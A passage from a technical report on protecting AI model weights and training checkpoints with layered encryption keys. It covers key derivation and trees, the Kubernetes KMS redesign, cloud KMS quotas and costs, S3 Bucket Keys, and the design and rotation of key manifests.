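To replace one tensor's key, the developer can change *info*, for example by adding a version number, and re-encrypt the tensor under the new derived key. Readers then have to look up each tensor's version, which brings back the per-tensor record that derivation was supposed to remove. Replacing the parent key instead would change all 70,000 data keys, so the developer would have to re-encrypt the full 2 TB.

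Anyone with a parent key can also derive every key below it again, so a developer can't withdraw one derived key from a reader who has the parent, or destroy one while any copy of the parent exists. This matters most for whole checkpoints. If a developer derives 2,000 checkpoint keys from one key for the run, they can't make checkpoint 731 unreadable by destroying its key. If the checkpoint keys were random, they would only have to erase every copy of that checkpoint's wrapped key.

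### Handing over a range with a key tree

With a single parent, a developer can share everything or can hand out data keys one at a time. A binary tree of keys gives them something in between. Burkhalter, Hithnawi and colleagues (2018), in *TimeCrypt*, a database for encrypted streams of measurements, use one to share a stretch of time. Each key $x$ in the tree produces two children:

$$\text{left} = H(0 \,\|\, x) \qquad \text{right} = H(1 \,\|\, x)$$

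$H$ is a hash function. The software repeats this until it has enough keys in the bottom row, called leaves, and uses the leaves to make the data keys. A tree with eight leaves looks like this:

```
                     root
            0                   1
       00        01        10        11
      0   1     2   3     4   5     6   7
```

Someone allowed to read items 1 to 6 gets four keys: leaf 1, node 01 (which produces leaves 2 and 3), node 10 (leaves 4 and 5) and leaf 6. They can't calculate leaf 0 or leaf 7, because that would require reversing the hash.

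The saving grows with the size of the tree. With 65,536 ($2^{16}$) leaves, at most 30 keys cover any unbroken range. The paths from the root to the first and last items in the range separate at some node. Below that node, the range takes up the right-hand end of one subtree and the left-hand end of another. Each subtree has at most $2^{15}$ leaves, so each end needs at most 15 keys.

Let $m$ be the number of leaves to cover in one of these subtrees. If $m$ is $2^{15}$, one key covers them all. Otherwise $m$ has at most 15 binary digits, and each digit that is 1 needs one smaller subtree. For instance, if $m$ is 13, or 1101 in binary, subtrees of 8, 4 and 1 leaves cover it. Each side therefore needs at most 15 keys, so the whole range needs at most 30. The range that leaves out only the first and last items needs all 30. In general, a tree with $2^n$ leaves needs at most $2(n-1)$ keys, for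 $n$ of 2 or more. *Delegatable Pseudorandom Functions and Applications* (Kiayias, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2013) proves that this kind of range sharing is secure.

The export's 70,000 tensors need a tree with 131,072 leaves, so at most 32 keys can cover any contiguous range of tensors. If the developer numbers the tensors layer by layer, a pipeline host that runs 15 layers can receive 32 or fewer keys in place of about 17,500 data keys. But this numbering scatters the matrices of expert 40 across the whole range, so someone who wants that expert from every layer needs at least 60 separate keys.

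Magarshak uses a flatter scheme in which each key covers one range, and the start and end of the range are part of that key's *info*. Every grant is a single key, but the owner has to choose the ranges before encrypting, because changing a range's start or end would change the key for the same data. With a binary tree, the developer can choose any range after encrypting.

The developer can also leave one item out of a tree by replacing the root with the 16 keys that branch off the path to that item. This agrees with the general limit in *RYDE* (2023), a digital signature scheme that uses the same trees, where revealing all $N$ leaves except a set $I$ takes at most $|I| \log_2(N/|I|)$ keys. The missing leaf is permanently lost once the developer erases every copy of the root and of the keys on the path, but until then a reader who kept the old root can still calculate it.

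For a model developer, a key tree solves a fairly small problem. A list of 17,500 data keys is only 560 KB, and a KMS can enforce the same grant by policy and revoke it later. A key tree is most useful when the recipient has to work without contacting the KMS. For example, a researcher on an isolated cluster who is studying how a model develops might need checkpoints 401 to 900, which a tree over the 2,000 checkpoints would cover with at most 20 keys.

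### Why Kubernetes gave up wrapping each object

The container system Kubernetes has moved from direct wrapping to derivation, and its developers published their reasons. Its API server keeps passwords and other secrets in a database called etcd. In the original scheme, KMS v1, the server generated a new data key each time it wrote an object and sent that key to an outside KMS for wrapping.

Kubernetes' *KEP-3299* (2022), the design proposal for the replacement, explains that the API server had no unwrapped keys in memory after a restart, so it fetched them from the KMS one after another. A cluster with many secrets took a long time to become ready and could hit the KMS's rate limit. Wrapping keys for a burst of new secrets could also hit the limit. Kubernetes (2022) also listed slow startup among the shortcomings of v1 when it announced the first version of v2.

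The developers first tried something close to double wrapping. They put a local KEK in the KMS plugin, a separate program that passes requests between the API server and the outside KMS. They rejected this design because the API server still had to call the plugin for every data key, and these calls took "in the order of 0.1s". But the 14,544 calls in their published measurements averaged about 30 milliseconds. Half took less than 6.4 milliseconds, and about one in 13 took more than 100. The delay came from calling another program. Parquet's software wraps data keys inside the process that writes the file, so this result doesn't count against double wrapping in Parquet.

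The 2023 beta version used one data key per startup and a counter to keep the nonces different. In a test that created 12,000 secrets, Kubernetes (2023) reported that 95% of encryptions took less than 80 microseconds, compared with 160 milliseconds in v1. The two tests ran on different clusters, so the exact ratio of 2,000 means little, but removing a network request from every write would explain a gap of roughly that size.

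The single key had a serious weakness because restoring a saved virtual machine could return the counter to an earlier value and cause the server to repeat a nonce. Kubernetes told users who restored machines this way not to use the feature.

The final version, stable since Kubernetes 1.29, generates a 32-byte seed at startup and has the KMS wrap it once. The API server replaces the seed whenever the KEK changes. For each write, it derives a single-use data key by passing 32 random bytes as the *info* input to HKDF's expand step, and it stores those random bytes unencrypted beside the object. Restoring an old machine is no longer a problem, because each write has a new key. In the developers' benchmark, requests took about as long with encryption as without it, and memory use rose by about 14%.

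A training job that goes back to an earlier checkpoint is much like a restored virtual machine, and random bytes in *info* would protect it in the same way. These bytes could replace the attempt number, which a restarted job might get wrong. All the processes that write pieces of one tensor would need to use the same bytes or record their own.

The Kubernetes case is weaker evidence about access. The API server already reads every secret in the cluster, so putting them all under one seed added little exposure. A model developer whose training and serving hosts should read different data needs a separate parent key for each kind of host.

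### What another level buys and costs

All three alternatives to direct wrapping reduce the number of requests needed to load the export from 70,000 to one. A second intermediate level can't reduce that number further, so it needs some other justification.

One advantage of layering the keys is that rewrapping takes less work, because a developer who replaces the key in the KMS has to rewrap only the keys directly below it. The table shows this for the 2,000 training checkpoints in one region, at 1,000 requests per second.

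| Keys directly below the KMS key | Keys to rewrap | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One per tensor | 560 million | 6.5 days |
| One per file | 512,000 | 8.5 minutes |
| One per checkpoint | 2,000 | 2 seconds |
| One for the whole run | 1 | Almost none |

Going from tensor keys to checkpoint keys saves nearly a week. Adding a key for the whole run above those saves two more seconds.

A level can also form a boundary between teams. InfoQ (2026) reports on a plugin from the security software company HashiCorp that keeps the KEK for a cluster's seed outside the cluster. Rich DuBose and Steve Almy, writing for HashiCorp, argue that an environment that stores sensitive data shouldn't also control the keys that protect it. At a model developer, a security team could run the KMS and decide who may use the class KEK, while the training team creates and deletes the checkpoint keys below it. The boundary exists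 only if different people control the two keys and no single account can unwrap both.

Each intermediate key also adds risk, because software outside the HSM has to hold it in memory, and stealing it exposes everything below it. In the expected-loss sum, a new key with a yearly leak probability of $p$ adds at most $pV$, where $V$ is the value of all the data it opens. The increase is small if the hosts that hold the new key already hold every data key below it, since an attacker who takes over such a host gains nothing extra, but large if each host previously held only a few data keys.

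Each extra level of keys adds a record that someone can delete or corrupt. If each level's record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unavailable, a reader that needs four records fails about 4 times in 10,000. Spare copies reduce that chance considerably, but the developer has to make them and check that they work.

### When to stop adding levels

These costs suggest starting with two levels, a KEK in the KMS and the data keys directly below it, and adding another only for a specific reason. There are two good ones:

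- Someone needs to grant, withdraw, delete or replace access to exactly the data that the new key would cover, and neither an existing key nor a KMS policy can do it.
- The KMS can't handle the data keys in the time available. If $N$ data keys need unwrapping, the KMS allows $r$ requests per second and the job can wait $T$ seconds, this happens when $N > rT$.

At 1,000 requests per second and a tolerable wait of one minute, the second limit is 60,000 keys. The export's 70,000 tensor keys exceed it, while the 256 file keys of a training checkpoint are far below it. The real rate depends on the service and on how many jobs share it. The same comparison works for rewrapping, but with a longer tolerable wait. Once a level reduces the number to one, this reason can't justify adding more levels.

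The designer should also check who would hold the new key. If holding it would let machines open data they couldn't open before, the new level undoes part of the separation between the keys below it.

A tidy-minded designer might propose a key for the organisation, one for each training run, one for each access class and one for each checkpoint, with the data keys beneath. That makes five levels. The rule removes at least two of them:

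| Proposed level | What only this key could do | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Nothing, since no reader needs every run | Leave it out |
| Run | Separate teams that work on different models | Combine it with the access class |
| Access class | Let serving hosts read the export but not the training checkpoints | Keep it, inside the KMS |
| Checkpoint | Allow one checkpoint to be shared or destroyed | Use it as the data key, or as the parent of tensor keys |

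If software had to unwrap an organisation key, the theft of that one key could expose all 84 PB. Many KMSs already protect their stored keys with a root key inside the HSM, and the developer doesn't need to build another.

The developer can separate keys by run without adding a layer of run keys. If two runs have two access classes each, the developer can create four KEKs in the KMS, with names and policies that identify the run and the class. Readers never handle a run key, and a mistake in one run's policy doesn't expose the other run.

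If one data key covers the whole checkpoint, the class KEK wraps it directly and there are two levels. If the developer wants each of the 256 training servers to open only its own file, the class KEK should wrap the 256 file keys directly, with KMS permissions that limit each server to its own file key. Adding a checkpoint key in between would save 255 KMS requests per checkpoint, but each server would need that key to unwrap its own file key and could then unwrap the other 255.

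The developer could avoid that by having the job launcher hold the checkpoint key and send each server only its file key. The launcher then becomes the main target for attackers, and the KMS no longer decides which server gets which file.

A third level makes sense when the file format requires a key per tensor. The class KEK then wraps one random key for each checkpoint or export, and the software derives the tensor keys from it. The developer can still destroy or replace one checkpoint's key without affecting other checkpoints. They can't do the same for a single tensor, but they would rarely want to, because nearly every reader of an export needs all its tensors.

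## Counting KMS requests, quotas and fees

The previous section assumed a KMS that handles 1,000 requests per second. Default rates at the big cloud providers run from 100 to 100,000, so a designer has to work out how many requests a key layout produces and compare the total with the service in question:

$$R = L \times K \times N - C$$

$L$ is the number of loaders, $K$ is the number of keys each one must unwrap through the KMS, $N$ is the number of times each one loads the weights, and $C$ is the number of unwraps that a cache handles instead of the KMS. Keys that a loader unwraps or derives on its own machine don't count towards $K$, so double wrapping and key derivation can reduce $K$ from 70,000 to 1.

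A loader is any process that sends its own KMS requests. If eight processes on a server each unwrap the same keys, that server counts as eight loaders. A reviewer usually has to read the loading code to find out how many loaders a server runs.

### Starting 1,000 replicas at once

A serving fleet sometimes restarts all at once, for example after a software update or a power failure. Suppose 1,000 replicas of the example model start together with empty caches, and one process in each replica unwraps each of the 2 TB export's keys once. The fees below use AWS's price of $0.03 per 10,000 requests.

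| One data key per | Requests | At 100,000 per second | At 10,000 per second | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, wrapped directly | 70 million | 700 seconds | Nearly two hours | $210 |
| File | 200,000 | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | $0.60 |
| Export | 1,000 | Almost none | 0.1 seconds | Less than a cent |

The delay costs far more than the $210 in request fees. A replica with 2 TB of weights needs perhaps 16 large GPUs, so 1,000 replicas need 16,000. If those GPUs stand idle for 700 seconds, the developer loses about 3,100 GPU-hours, or $9,300 at an assumed $3 per hour. The KMS log also gains 70 million entries, which contain little useful information because every replica opened every tensor.

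The quota is only one of two limits on speed. If the KMS allows $r$ requests per second, each request takes $t$ seconds and a loader keeps $c$ requests in progress at a time, the start takes at least

$$T = \max\left(\frac{R}{r},\ \frac{K\,t}{c}\right)$$

At 10 milliseconds per request, a loader that unwraps 70,000 keys one after another takes 700 seconds, even with no other KMS traffic. Keeping 100 requests in progress cuts this to 7 seconds, which seems acceptable in a test with one replica, but that replica uses 10,000 requests per second, the entire quota in many AWS regions.

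### Saving a training checkpoint

With file keys, each of the 256 training servers requests one new data key from the KMS, so a save takes 256 requests. Shard keys take 2,048 requests. A single checkpoint key takes one request if the process that obtains it passes it to the others, or 2,048 if each of the others unwraps it through the KMS.

Tensor keys can require far more requests, because each of the 2,048 processes writes slices of nearly all 280,000 arrays. If every process gets every key through the KMS, one save takes 2,048 × 280,000 = 573 million requests. At 100,000 requests per second, that takes 96 minutes, so a job that saved every hour would fall further behind with each save. The fee would be about $1,720 per checkpoint, or $3.4 million for 2,000 checkpoints. If one process obtained each key and shared it with the others, the total per checkpoint would fall to 280,000 requests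 and 84 cents.

### AWS quotas and prices

AWS's *Request quotas* lists one shared limit for encrypting, decrypting, generating data keys and rewrapping with symmetric keys. The default is 100,000 requests per second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, 20,000 in Ohio, Singapore, Sydney, Tokyo, Frankfurt and London, and 10,000 in most other regions. Some worked examples on the same page still use older, lower numbers, so the table is the better source.

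The limit covers all of an account's KMS requests in a region, including those that services such as S3 send on its behalf, so an unrelated analytics job can slow down a fleet start. Health checks can also count. In the original Kubernetes scheme, the server checked its KMS plugin by encrypting and decrypting data, which cost money in cloud environments.

According to AWS's *Quotas*, each account has separate limits in each region, and almost all of them can be raised on request. A request to use another account's key counts against the limits of the account that sent it. A developer can therefore put training and serving in separate accounts so that starting a serving fleet can't hold up a checkpoint save.

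AWS also charges $1 a month for each KMS key, plus another $1 a month for each of the first two times the developer rotates it (replaces its key material). It charges nothing to keep wrapped data keys, because the developer stores them. An account can have 100,000 KMS keys of its own per region by default, and it can create only five per second.

These numbers rule out wrapping each data key with a separate KMS key that has its own policy. The table shows the cost for the 2,000 training checkpoints in one region.

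| One KMS key per | KMS keys | Monthly price before rotation | Time to create them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access class | A handful | A few dollars | About a second |
| Checkpoint | 2,000 | $2,000 | 7 minutes |
| File | 512,000 | $512,000 | 28 hours |
| Tensor | 560 million | $560 million | 3.5 years |

Using one KMS key per checkpoint is affordable. Using one per file would take five times as many keys as the default limit allows, so AWS would have to agree to raise it.

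A cheaper way to let each training server open only its own file is to use AWS grants, which are permissions attached to a KMS key that software can create and remove. A job launcher could create one for each server. AWS allows 50 new grants per second and 50,000 per key, so creating grants for 256 servers takes about five seconds. If the launcher never removes old grants, the 196th launch of that size will exceed the key's limit.

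### Google Cloud, Azure and dedicated HSMs

Since 16 February 2026, Google has measured KMS usage in tokens per minute, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas*. A symmetric encryption or decryption uses 100 tokens. The default limits are about 1,000 operations per second for keys in software and 500 for keys in an HSM. Both are soft limits, so Google serves extra requests when it has the capacity. Keys held in an outside company's system have a hard limit of 100 operations per second. Google recommends that new projects expecting heavy use either turn on automatic quota adjustment and increase traffic gradually over one to two weeks, or request a higher limit in advance. Starting a fleet causes a sudden burst of requests, so a developer would want to request the higher limit.

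Azure's Managed HSM has no request quota, so its hardware sets the only limit. Microsoft measured about 2,200 unwraps per second on one partition with a single 256-bit AES key. Each instance has three partitions, but maintenance occasionally takes some of them offline, so Microsoft advises anyone who needs a guaranteed rate to plan for the capacity of one partition. Microsoft also warns that spreading the work over hundreds of keys is slower, so one KEK per access class is good for speed as well as simplicity.

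AWS customers who want their own HSMs can rent a CloudHSM cluster and either connect to it directly or use it through the KMS as a custom key store. A custom key store handles 1,800 requests per second, and AWS does not raise that limit. For direct connections, AWS allows 900 client connections per cluster. With its current software each application counts as one, so the example fleet's 1,000 replicas can't all connect at once.

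| Service | Default unwraps per second | Fleet start, tensor keys | Fleet start, file keys | Keys it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, largest regions | 100,000 | 12 minutes | 2 seconds | 100,000 per region, adjustable |
| AWS KMS, most regions | 10,000 | 2 hours | 20 seconds | 100,000 per region, adjustable |
| AWS custom key store | 1,800 | 11 hours | 2 minutes | For CloudHSM, the cluster's limit |
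| Azure Managed HSM | 2,200 to 6,600 | 3 to 9 hours | 30 to 90 seconds | 5,000 per instance |
| Google Cloud, software keys | 1,000 (soft) | 19 hours | 3 minutes | No limit |
| Google Cloud, HSM keys | 500 (soft) | 39 hours | 7 minutes | No limit |

A CloudHSM cluster holds up to 3,300 keys on the older hardware type and 16,666 on the newer one, and AWS doesn't raise either limit. Adding HSMs to a cluster makes it faster but doesn't increase the number of keys it can hold. Microsoft allows five Managed HSM instances per subscription in a region, for a total of 25,000 keys, and limits each key to 100 versions. A developer who rotated a KEK every week would reach that version limit in less than two years.

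AWS and Google charge about the same per request. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists $0.03 per 10,000 operations, about $0.06 per month for each active version of a software key, and about $1 for an HSM key. Google keeps charging for old versions until the developer destroys them, which isn't safe while any data key is still wrapped under them.

Dedicated hardware costs thousands of dollars per month regardless of use. In AWS's example, two HSMs at $1.60 per hour each cost a total of $2,380.80 for a 31-day month. CostBench's *Azure Key Vault pricing verification* recorded $3.20 per hour for a Managed HSM pool in June 2026, which gives the same total. Google's single-tenant HSM costs about $3,500 per month, including 15,000 key versions and all operations.

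### Which limit binds first

When the developer stores data keys in wrapped form, request rate limits become a problem long before fees do. A fleet start with tensor keys costs $210 at AWS or Google prices, but at default rate limits it can take from 12 minutes to more than a day. Storage in the KMS doesn't matter because the KMS holds only the KEK.

When keys are stored in an HSM, storage capacity is the first limit reached. The export's 70,000 tensor keys would exceed the capacity of every HSM product above that has a fixed limit, and even of five Azure instances combined. Its 200 file keys would fit in any of them, but the 512,000 file keys for a region's training checkpoints would not. The example supports Microsoft's advice to keep only the KEK in the HSM and wrap lower keys with it.

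Fees become the limiting factor before quotas mainly when a service sends requests all day. At 10,000 requests per second, fees come to about $2,600 per day, yet the service stays within the default quota in every AWS region.

### Amazon S3 Bucket Keys

The loaders described so far do their own decryption. A developer can instead leave encryption to the storage service. With S3's server-side encryption under KMS keys, S3 uses a separate data key for each object, decrypts the object when someone reads it, and never sends the reader the key.

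This arrangement can produce more KMS requests than there are files. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains that S3 normally contacts the KMS for every request for an encrypted object. Loaders often fetch a large file in many small ranges, and each range is a separate request. If a replica reads the 2 TB, 200-file export in 8 MiB ranges, it makes about 238,000 requests. Starting 1,000 replicas then sends the KMS about 238 million requests, over three times as many as with tensor keys.

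Bucket Keys reduce this number by adding a temporary key between the KMS key and the data keys:

1. S3 gets a short-lived bucket-level key from the KMS and holds it for a limited time.
2. When someone writes an object, S3 uses the bucket-level key to create the object's data key.
3. When a new requester reads an object, S3 asks the KMS for the bucket-level key, so the KMS logs at least one request per requester.
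4. While S3 holds that key, it serves the requester's other reads without contacting the KMS.

AWS says S3 Bucket Keys can cut request costs by up to 99%, but published results vary. AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* reports that some analytics customers had been saving only 55% because every temporary login counted as a new requester. After AWS let logins with the same role and permissions share a bucket-level key, savings for those workloads rose to as much as 99%. In the same article, the payments company Pomelo reports a 95% reduction. The marketing-data company Simon Data cut its KMS bill by more than 80%, according to AWS's *Reduce encryption costs by using Amazon S3 Bucket Keys on existing objects*. AWS chose which customers to write about, so a typical saving may be smaller.

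A serving fleet should save many KMS requests, because its replicas share one role and read the same files. Training servers may save fewer, because S3 treats the 256 servers as 256 requesters if the launcher gives each one its own narrower permissions.

Bucket Keys remove most of the audit detail from KMS logs. There are fewer entries, and they name the bucket instead of the object. Simon Data relied on that detail when it searched its KMS logs for the names of objects that people had recently read, and converted only those to Bucket Keys. The same search on the converted objects would now return only the name of their bucket. S3 can log object reads separately, but a developer has to turn that on before an incident for the log to cover it.

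Policy rules about single objects stop working too, so the developer must rewrite them for the whole bucket. S3 doesn't recheck the key policy while it holds the bucket-level key. If the developer removes a stolen role from the key policy, the thief may still be able to read objects until that key expires, unless the developer also withdraws the role's access to the bucket.

Access classes stay separate with bucket-level keys, because S3 shares such a key only among objects under the same KMS key. AWS describes shared buckets in which each customer uses their own KMS key and can withdraw access to it. For model weights, it makes sense to give each access class its own bucket as well as its own KMS key, so that the bucket's name in the log at least identifies the class.

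Turning on Bucket Keys affects only new objects. To convert an old one, the developer has to copy it onto itself. The basic copy operation only handles objects up to 5 GB, so the example's 10 GB and 55 GB files need a multipart copy. If the bucket keeps old versions, copying a file doubles its storage until someone deletes the original. Converting old training checkpoints that nobody reads would save nothing.

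Bucket Keys are therefore a good choice for a serving export that S3 encrypts and loaders read in many ranges. A developer who encrypts the files before uploading them, with one key per file, pays at most 60 cents in KMS fees per fleet start and has little reason to give up the object names.

### How an overloaded design shows itself

The clearest sign of throttling is an error from the KMS. AWS rejects excess requests with a `ThrottlingException` and HTTP status 400, which programs usually treat as a mistake in the request. Google Cloud returns status 429 ("too many requests"), so a dashboard that counts only 429s will miss throttling at AWS.

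The error may also appear in a step that seems unrelated to keys. Bookman's *Increase quota requested for CryptoRequestsPerMinutePerProject for Terra projects*, a support request from users of a research computing platform, describes large batches of jobs that failed while downloading their software images. Each job first had to decrypt a password, but Google's KMS rejected the decryption requests, and the job stopped after three attempts.

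Peak traffic can exceed a KMS request quota even when average traffic is well below it. In *Reducing KMS Costs with S3 Bucket Encryption*, Mencarelli describes a company that hit AWS's limit in production when the limit was still 50,000 requests per second. The company was sending about 500 million requests per day, an average of 5,800 per second, but a reporting tool reloaded its data every hour on the hour, and those loads reached the limit. The first sign had come days earlier, when the finance team noticed that KMS fees had risen from a few hundred dollars per day to a few thousand.

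Slow restarts are another symptom, because a restart empties the cache. *KMS v2 on Azure Kubernetes Service now Supporting Encryption of Secrets* (CocoWang, 2023) reports that Azure Kubernetes Service supported only 2,000 encrypted secrets under the original Kubernetes scheme because of this problem. The newer version of Kubernetes reports the number of keys in its cache, which is roughly the number of KMS requests the next restart will need. A model loader could usefully report the same number.

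Retries can turn a short overload into a complete failure. Suppose the 1,000 replicas use file keys and send all 200,000 requests in the same second, in a region that allows 10,000 per second. The KMS serves 10,000 and rejects 190,000. If the loaders retry once per second, they get all their keys after 20 seconds but send 2.1 million requests. If they give up after three attempts, as in Bookman's case, only 30,000 requests (15%) succeed. Each replica needs all 200 of its keys, so almost certainly none of them starts. If the failed replicas restart with empty caches, the same thing happens.

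### What to change first

The developer can use the ratio $R/r$ to see which kind of fix can work. In the retry example it is only 20 seconds, so the key layout is fine and the timing is the problem. The replicas should start at slightly different times, and a loader whose request fails should wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that the loaders don't all retry together. Some AWS libraries handle these retries automatically. Mencarelli's company also first spread out its hourly loads, which stopped it hitting the limit. It then turned on Bucket Keys and converted its old data, which cut traffic from 500 million requests per day to 38 million.

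With tensor keys and a quota of 10,000 requests per second, $R/r$ is nearly two hours, and the start takes that long regardless of the order in which requests arrive. The quickest remedy is a higher quota, if the provider offers one. A small program on each server can also keep the keys in memory while the serving software restarts, which raises $C$. But the program doesn't help after a power failure, and its copies of the keys keep working after the developer withdraws the server's permission.

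When an application generates too many data keys, AWS suggests caching and reusing them. Each key would then encrypt several checkpoint files, so a leaked key would expose more data.

The developer can fix this permanently by reducing $K$, without re-encrypting any weights. A maintenance job unwraps the export's 70,000 tensor keys once, rewraps them under a new local KEK, and has the KMS wrap that KEK. It then writes the new wrapped keys into the 200 file headers and signs the headers again if the format requires it. The KMS requests take 7 seconds at 10,000 per second and cost 21 cents. The next fleet start needs 1,000 requests instead of 70 million. Each replica now holds a key to the whole export, but it already had to hold all 70,000 tensor keys to load the model.

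## Keeping key records across checkpoints and regions

Rewrapping one export's keys means updating 200 file headers. The training checkpoints consist of 512,000 files in each region, and the developer may keep them for years while staff, KEKs and perhaps ciphers change. Those files can be read only as long as someone can match each one to its key.

### What each manifest entry records

A key manifest entry should contain enough information for someone with the ciphertext and KMS permission to decrypt the file without the original team's help. It should also let an investigator list everything a leaked key can decrypt.

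| Field | Why the entry needs it |
|---|---|
| Permanent entry ID | Logs can refer to the key even after someone moves or renames the file |
| Checkpoint ID, and the tensor, shard or file covered | The reader rebuilds the associated data from it |
| File location, encrypted length and checksum | The reader finds the file and notices if part of it is missing |
| Wrapped data key | The ciphertext is useless without it |
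| KEK's ID and region, and the date of wrapping | The reader knows which key to request, and a maintenance job can find entries still under an old KEK |
| Wrapping algorithm | If the algorithm becomes doubtful, the developer can list every affected key |
| Cipher, segment size and nonce rule | Decryption fails if the reader gets any of them wrong |
| Save attempt number | It distinguishes a retry from the failed save before it |
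| Access class | A reviewer can compare it with the KEK's actual policy |
| State (pending, live or destroyed) | It distinguishes a deliberate deletion from an accident |

The manifest as a whole also needs a version number, a count of the files it should list, a signature, and the name of the signing algorithm.

Published records are shorter. The key record in *IcebergEncryptedKey*, from the database company Materialize's code for reading Iceberg tables, has a key ID, the encrypted key material, an optional ID for the key that encrypted it, and a free-form list of properties. For each data file, Apache Iceberg stores the key and a unique file ID that goes into the associated data. It also stores the file's length for some formats, but not for Parquet. Proposed Iceberg documentation, quoted in a code-review comment by szlta, explains that the length reveals when someone has cut off the end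 of a file. Parquet probably doesn't need the length because its footer is at the end, so a shortened file has no footer.

Iceberg also uses the KEK's creation time as associated data when it encrypts a manifest list's key. If someone changes that time, perhaps to keep an old KEK in use, Iceberg can no longer decrypt the manifest list's key.

### File header, sidecar or central catalogue

The wrapped keys can go in the header of each weight file, in a small separate file beside the weights (a sidecar), or in a central database.

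A wrapped key in a file's header is copied with the file, so a copy on an isolated cluster still has it. However, this makes changing the KEK harder. Apache Parquet's specification notes that replacing a master key means modifying the data file if the wrapped keys are inside it, but not if they are stored separately. Object storage generally can't edit part of an object in place, so the developer has to create a new 55 GB object to change one wrapped key. S3 can build it from a new header and pieces of the old object, without sending the weights over the developer's network. Each piece can be at most 5 GB, so this takes at least 11 copy requests per file, or 5.6 million for a region.

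The format from Zhu and colleagues keeps wrapped keys in the header, and its library includes functions that rewrap a whole file's keys or only a header's. The header's signature covers the wrapped keys, so a rewrapping job must also sign the header again. A job that has the signing key could also sign a header with two tensors swapped, so the developer should guard the job against misuse.

With a sidecar file, the developer can replace every wrapped key in a checkpoint without changing the weight files. But someone can copy the weights and forget the sidecar. When Parquet stores keys separately, it looks them up by file path, so renaming a file could also break the link between the file and its keys. Using a permanent file ID instead of the path avoids that problem.

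A central catalogue is the easiest to search, because a single query can list every key under an old KEK. The database can also update related records together. But the catalogue is a single point of failure for every checkpoint, and restoring it from last week's backup loses the keys added since then and brings back keys the developer deliberately erased.

For training checkpoints, one signed sidecar manifest per checkpoint seems best, with a small catalogue that stores each manifest's current version and checksum. The catalogue then has 2,000 rows, and readers can use it to detect an outdated manifest even if its signature is still valid. Headers suit exports to a hosting partner, because those files have to work outside the developer's own systems.

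### How much space the records take

At the 0.25 KB per key measured for CryptoTensors, storage is cheap under every option:

| One data key per | Keys per checkpoint | Records per checkpoint | Keys for 2,000 checkpoints | Records for 2,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 280,000 | 70 MB | 560 million | 140 GB |
| Shard | 2,048 | 0.5 MB | 4.1 million | 1 GB |
| File | 256 | 64 KB | 512,000 | 128 MB |
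| Checkpoint | 1 | 0.25 KB | 2,000 | 0.5 MB |

Even 140 GB of key records is only 0.0005% of the 28 PB they describe. The number of records is a greater burden than their size. A database with 560 million rows needs proper administration, whereas 128 MB of file-key records fits in a laptop's memory, and a reviewer can check all of them with a short script.

### Replacing a KEK or a data key

The table compares replacing a KEK, which requires rewrapping, with replacing a leaked data key, which requires re-encryption. It covers one region, with the KEK directly above the data keys.

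| One data key per | Keys to rewrap for a new KEK | Data to re-encrypt after one data key leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 560 million | 50 MB |
| Shard | 4.1 million | 6.8 GB |
| File | 512,000 | 55 GB |
| Checkpoint | 2,000 | 14 TB |

Using more data keys, each covering less data, reduces the work of replacing a leaked data key, which is rare, but increases the work of replacing a KEK, which is routine. If the KEK and the wrapped keys both leak, all the data keys are exposed, and the developer has to re-encrypt 28 PB under any of the four options. Decrypting that much data at 31 GiB per second, the speed Tensorizer reached, would take one server nearly ten days, not including the time to re-encrypt and write it.

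Cloud providers use "rotation" for something weaker than either job. When a developer rotates a KMS key, AWS creates new key material for future use but leaves existing data keys and data unchanged. Its documentation warns that this does not help if a data key has been compromised. AWS also confirms that old volumes and snapshots in its disk-storage service stay under the old material, which the KMS keeps using to decrypt them. Each entry therefore needs a wrapping date, because a dashboard can show that a KEK was rotated last month while all 2,000 checkpoints still depend on the version from three years ago.

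The developer can instead create a separate KMS key and switch to it, as AWS's *Rotate keys manually* describes. The new key has a different ID, so every record must include the ID of the key that wrapped it. Iceberg doesn't allow this switch because its catalog must keep the same master key ID for the table's lifetime. A checkpoint manifest shouldn't have that rule, since a developer may need to stop using a suspect key.

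### Wrapped keys in files that nobody rewrites

Iceberg never changes a manifest after writing it. If manifests contained data keys wrapped directly under the master key, Iceberg would have to replace every manifest in the table whenever the master key changed.

The developers considered putting a KEK between the master key and the data keys. The manifests would hold data keys wrapped under the KEK, and the table's metadata, which changes anyway, would hold the wrapped KEK. Replacing the master key would then mean rewrapping only a few KEKs, but changing a KEK would require new manifests. Jack, one of the developers, asked on the project's mailing list whether such a system would still meet security standards if only the master key rotated.

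The released version replaces KEKs only for new data. Snowflake's *Apache Iceberg™ 1.11 Released* says KEKs now rotate automatically when they expire, and Iceberg's documentation adds that old ones remain for existing snapshots. The Rust design quoted by xanderbailey tracks each KEK's age with a timestamp. Rotation limits how much data any one KEK can open, but a KEK that leaked in its first year still opens that year's snapshots.

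Checkpoint files have the same problem if their headers hold the wrapped keys, because changing the KEK would mean rewriting 28 PB. Storing the wrapped keys in a sidecar manifest mostly solves this, since the developer can replace the 64 KB manifest whenever the KEK changes and doesn't need an extra KEK to avoid rewrites.

### What rewrapping cannot undo

After a rewrap, an attacker who copied the old wrapped keys can still open them with the old KEK. Wrapped keys are also much easier to steal than weights. With file keys, the wrapped keys for a whole region fit in 128 MB, which an attacker could copy in seconds and keep until they can use the KEK. Rewrapping helps against that attacker only if the developer destroys the old KEK before it leaks or the attacker gets permission to use it. Until the developer destroys it, old wrapped keys in backups and earlier versions of the manifest are as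 useful to an attacker as current ones.

### When a public-key algorithm becomes doubtful

The KEKs in the example are symmetric, but some systems wrap keys with public-key cryptography, in which anyone with the public key can wrap a key but only the holder of the private key can unwrap it. A training server with only the public key could save checkpoints but not open old ones. The Weight Custody Manifest's broker also sends the model key to the serving software this way. If someone finds a way to calculate the private key from the public key, every data key wrapped with that public key is exposed, just as if a KEK had leaked.

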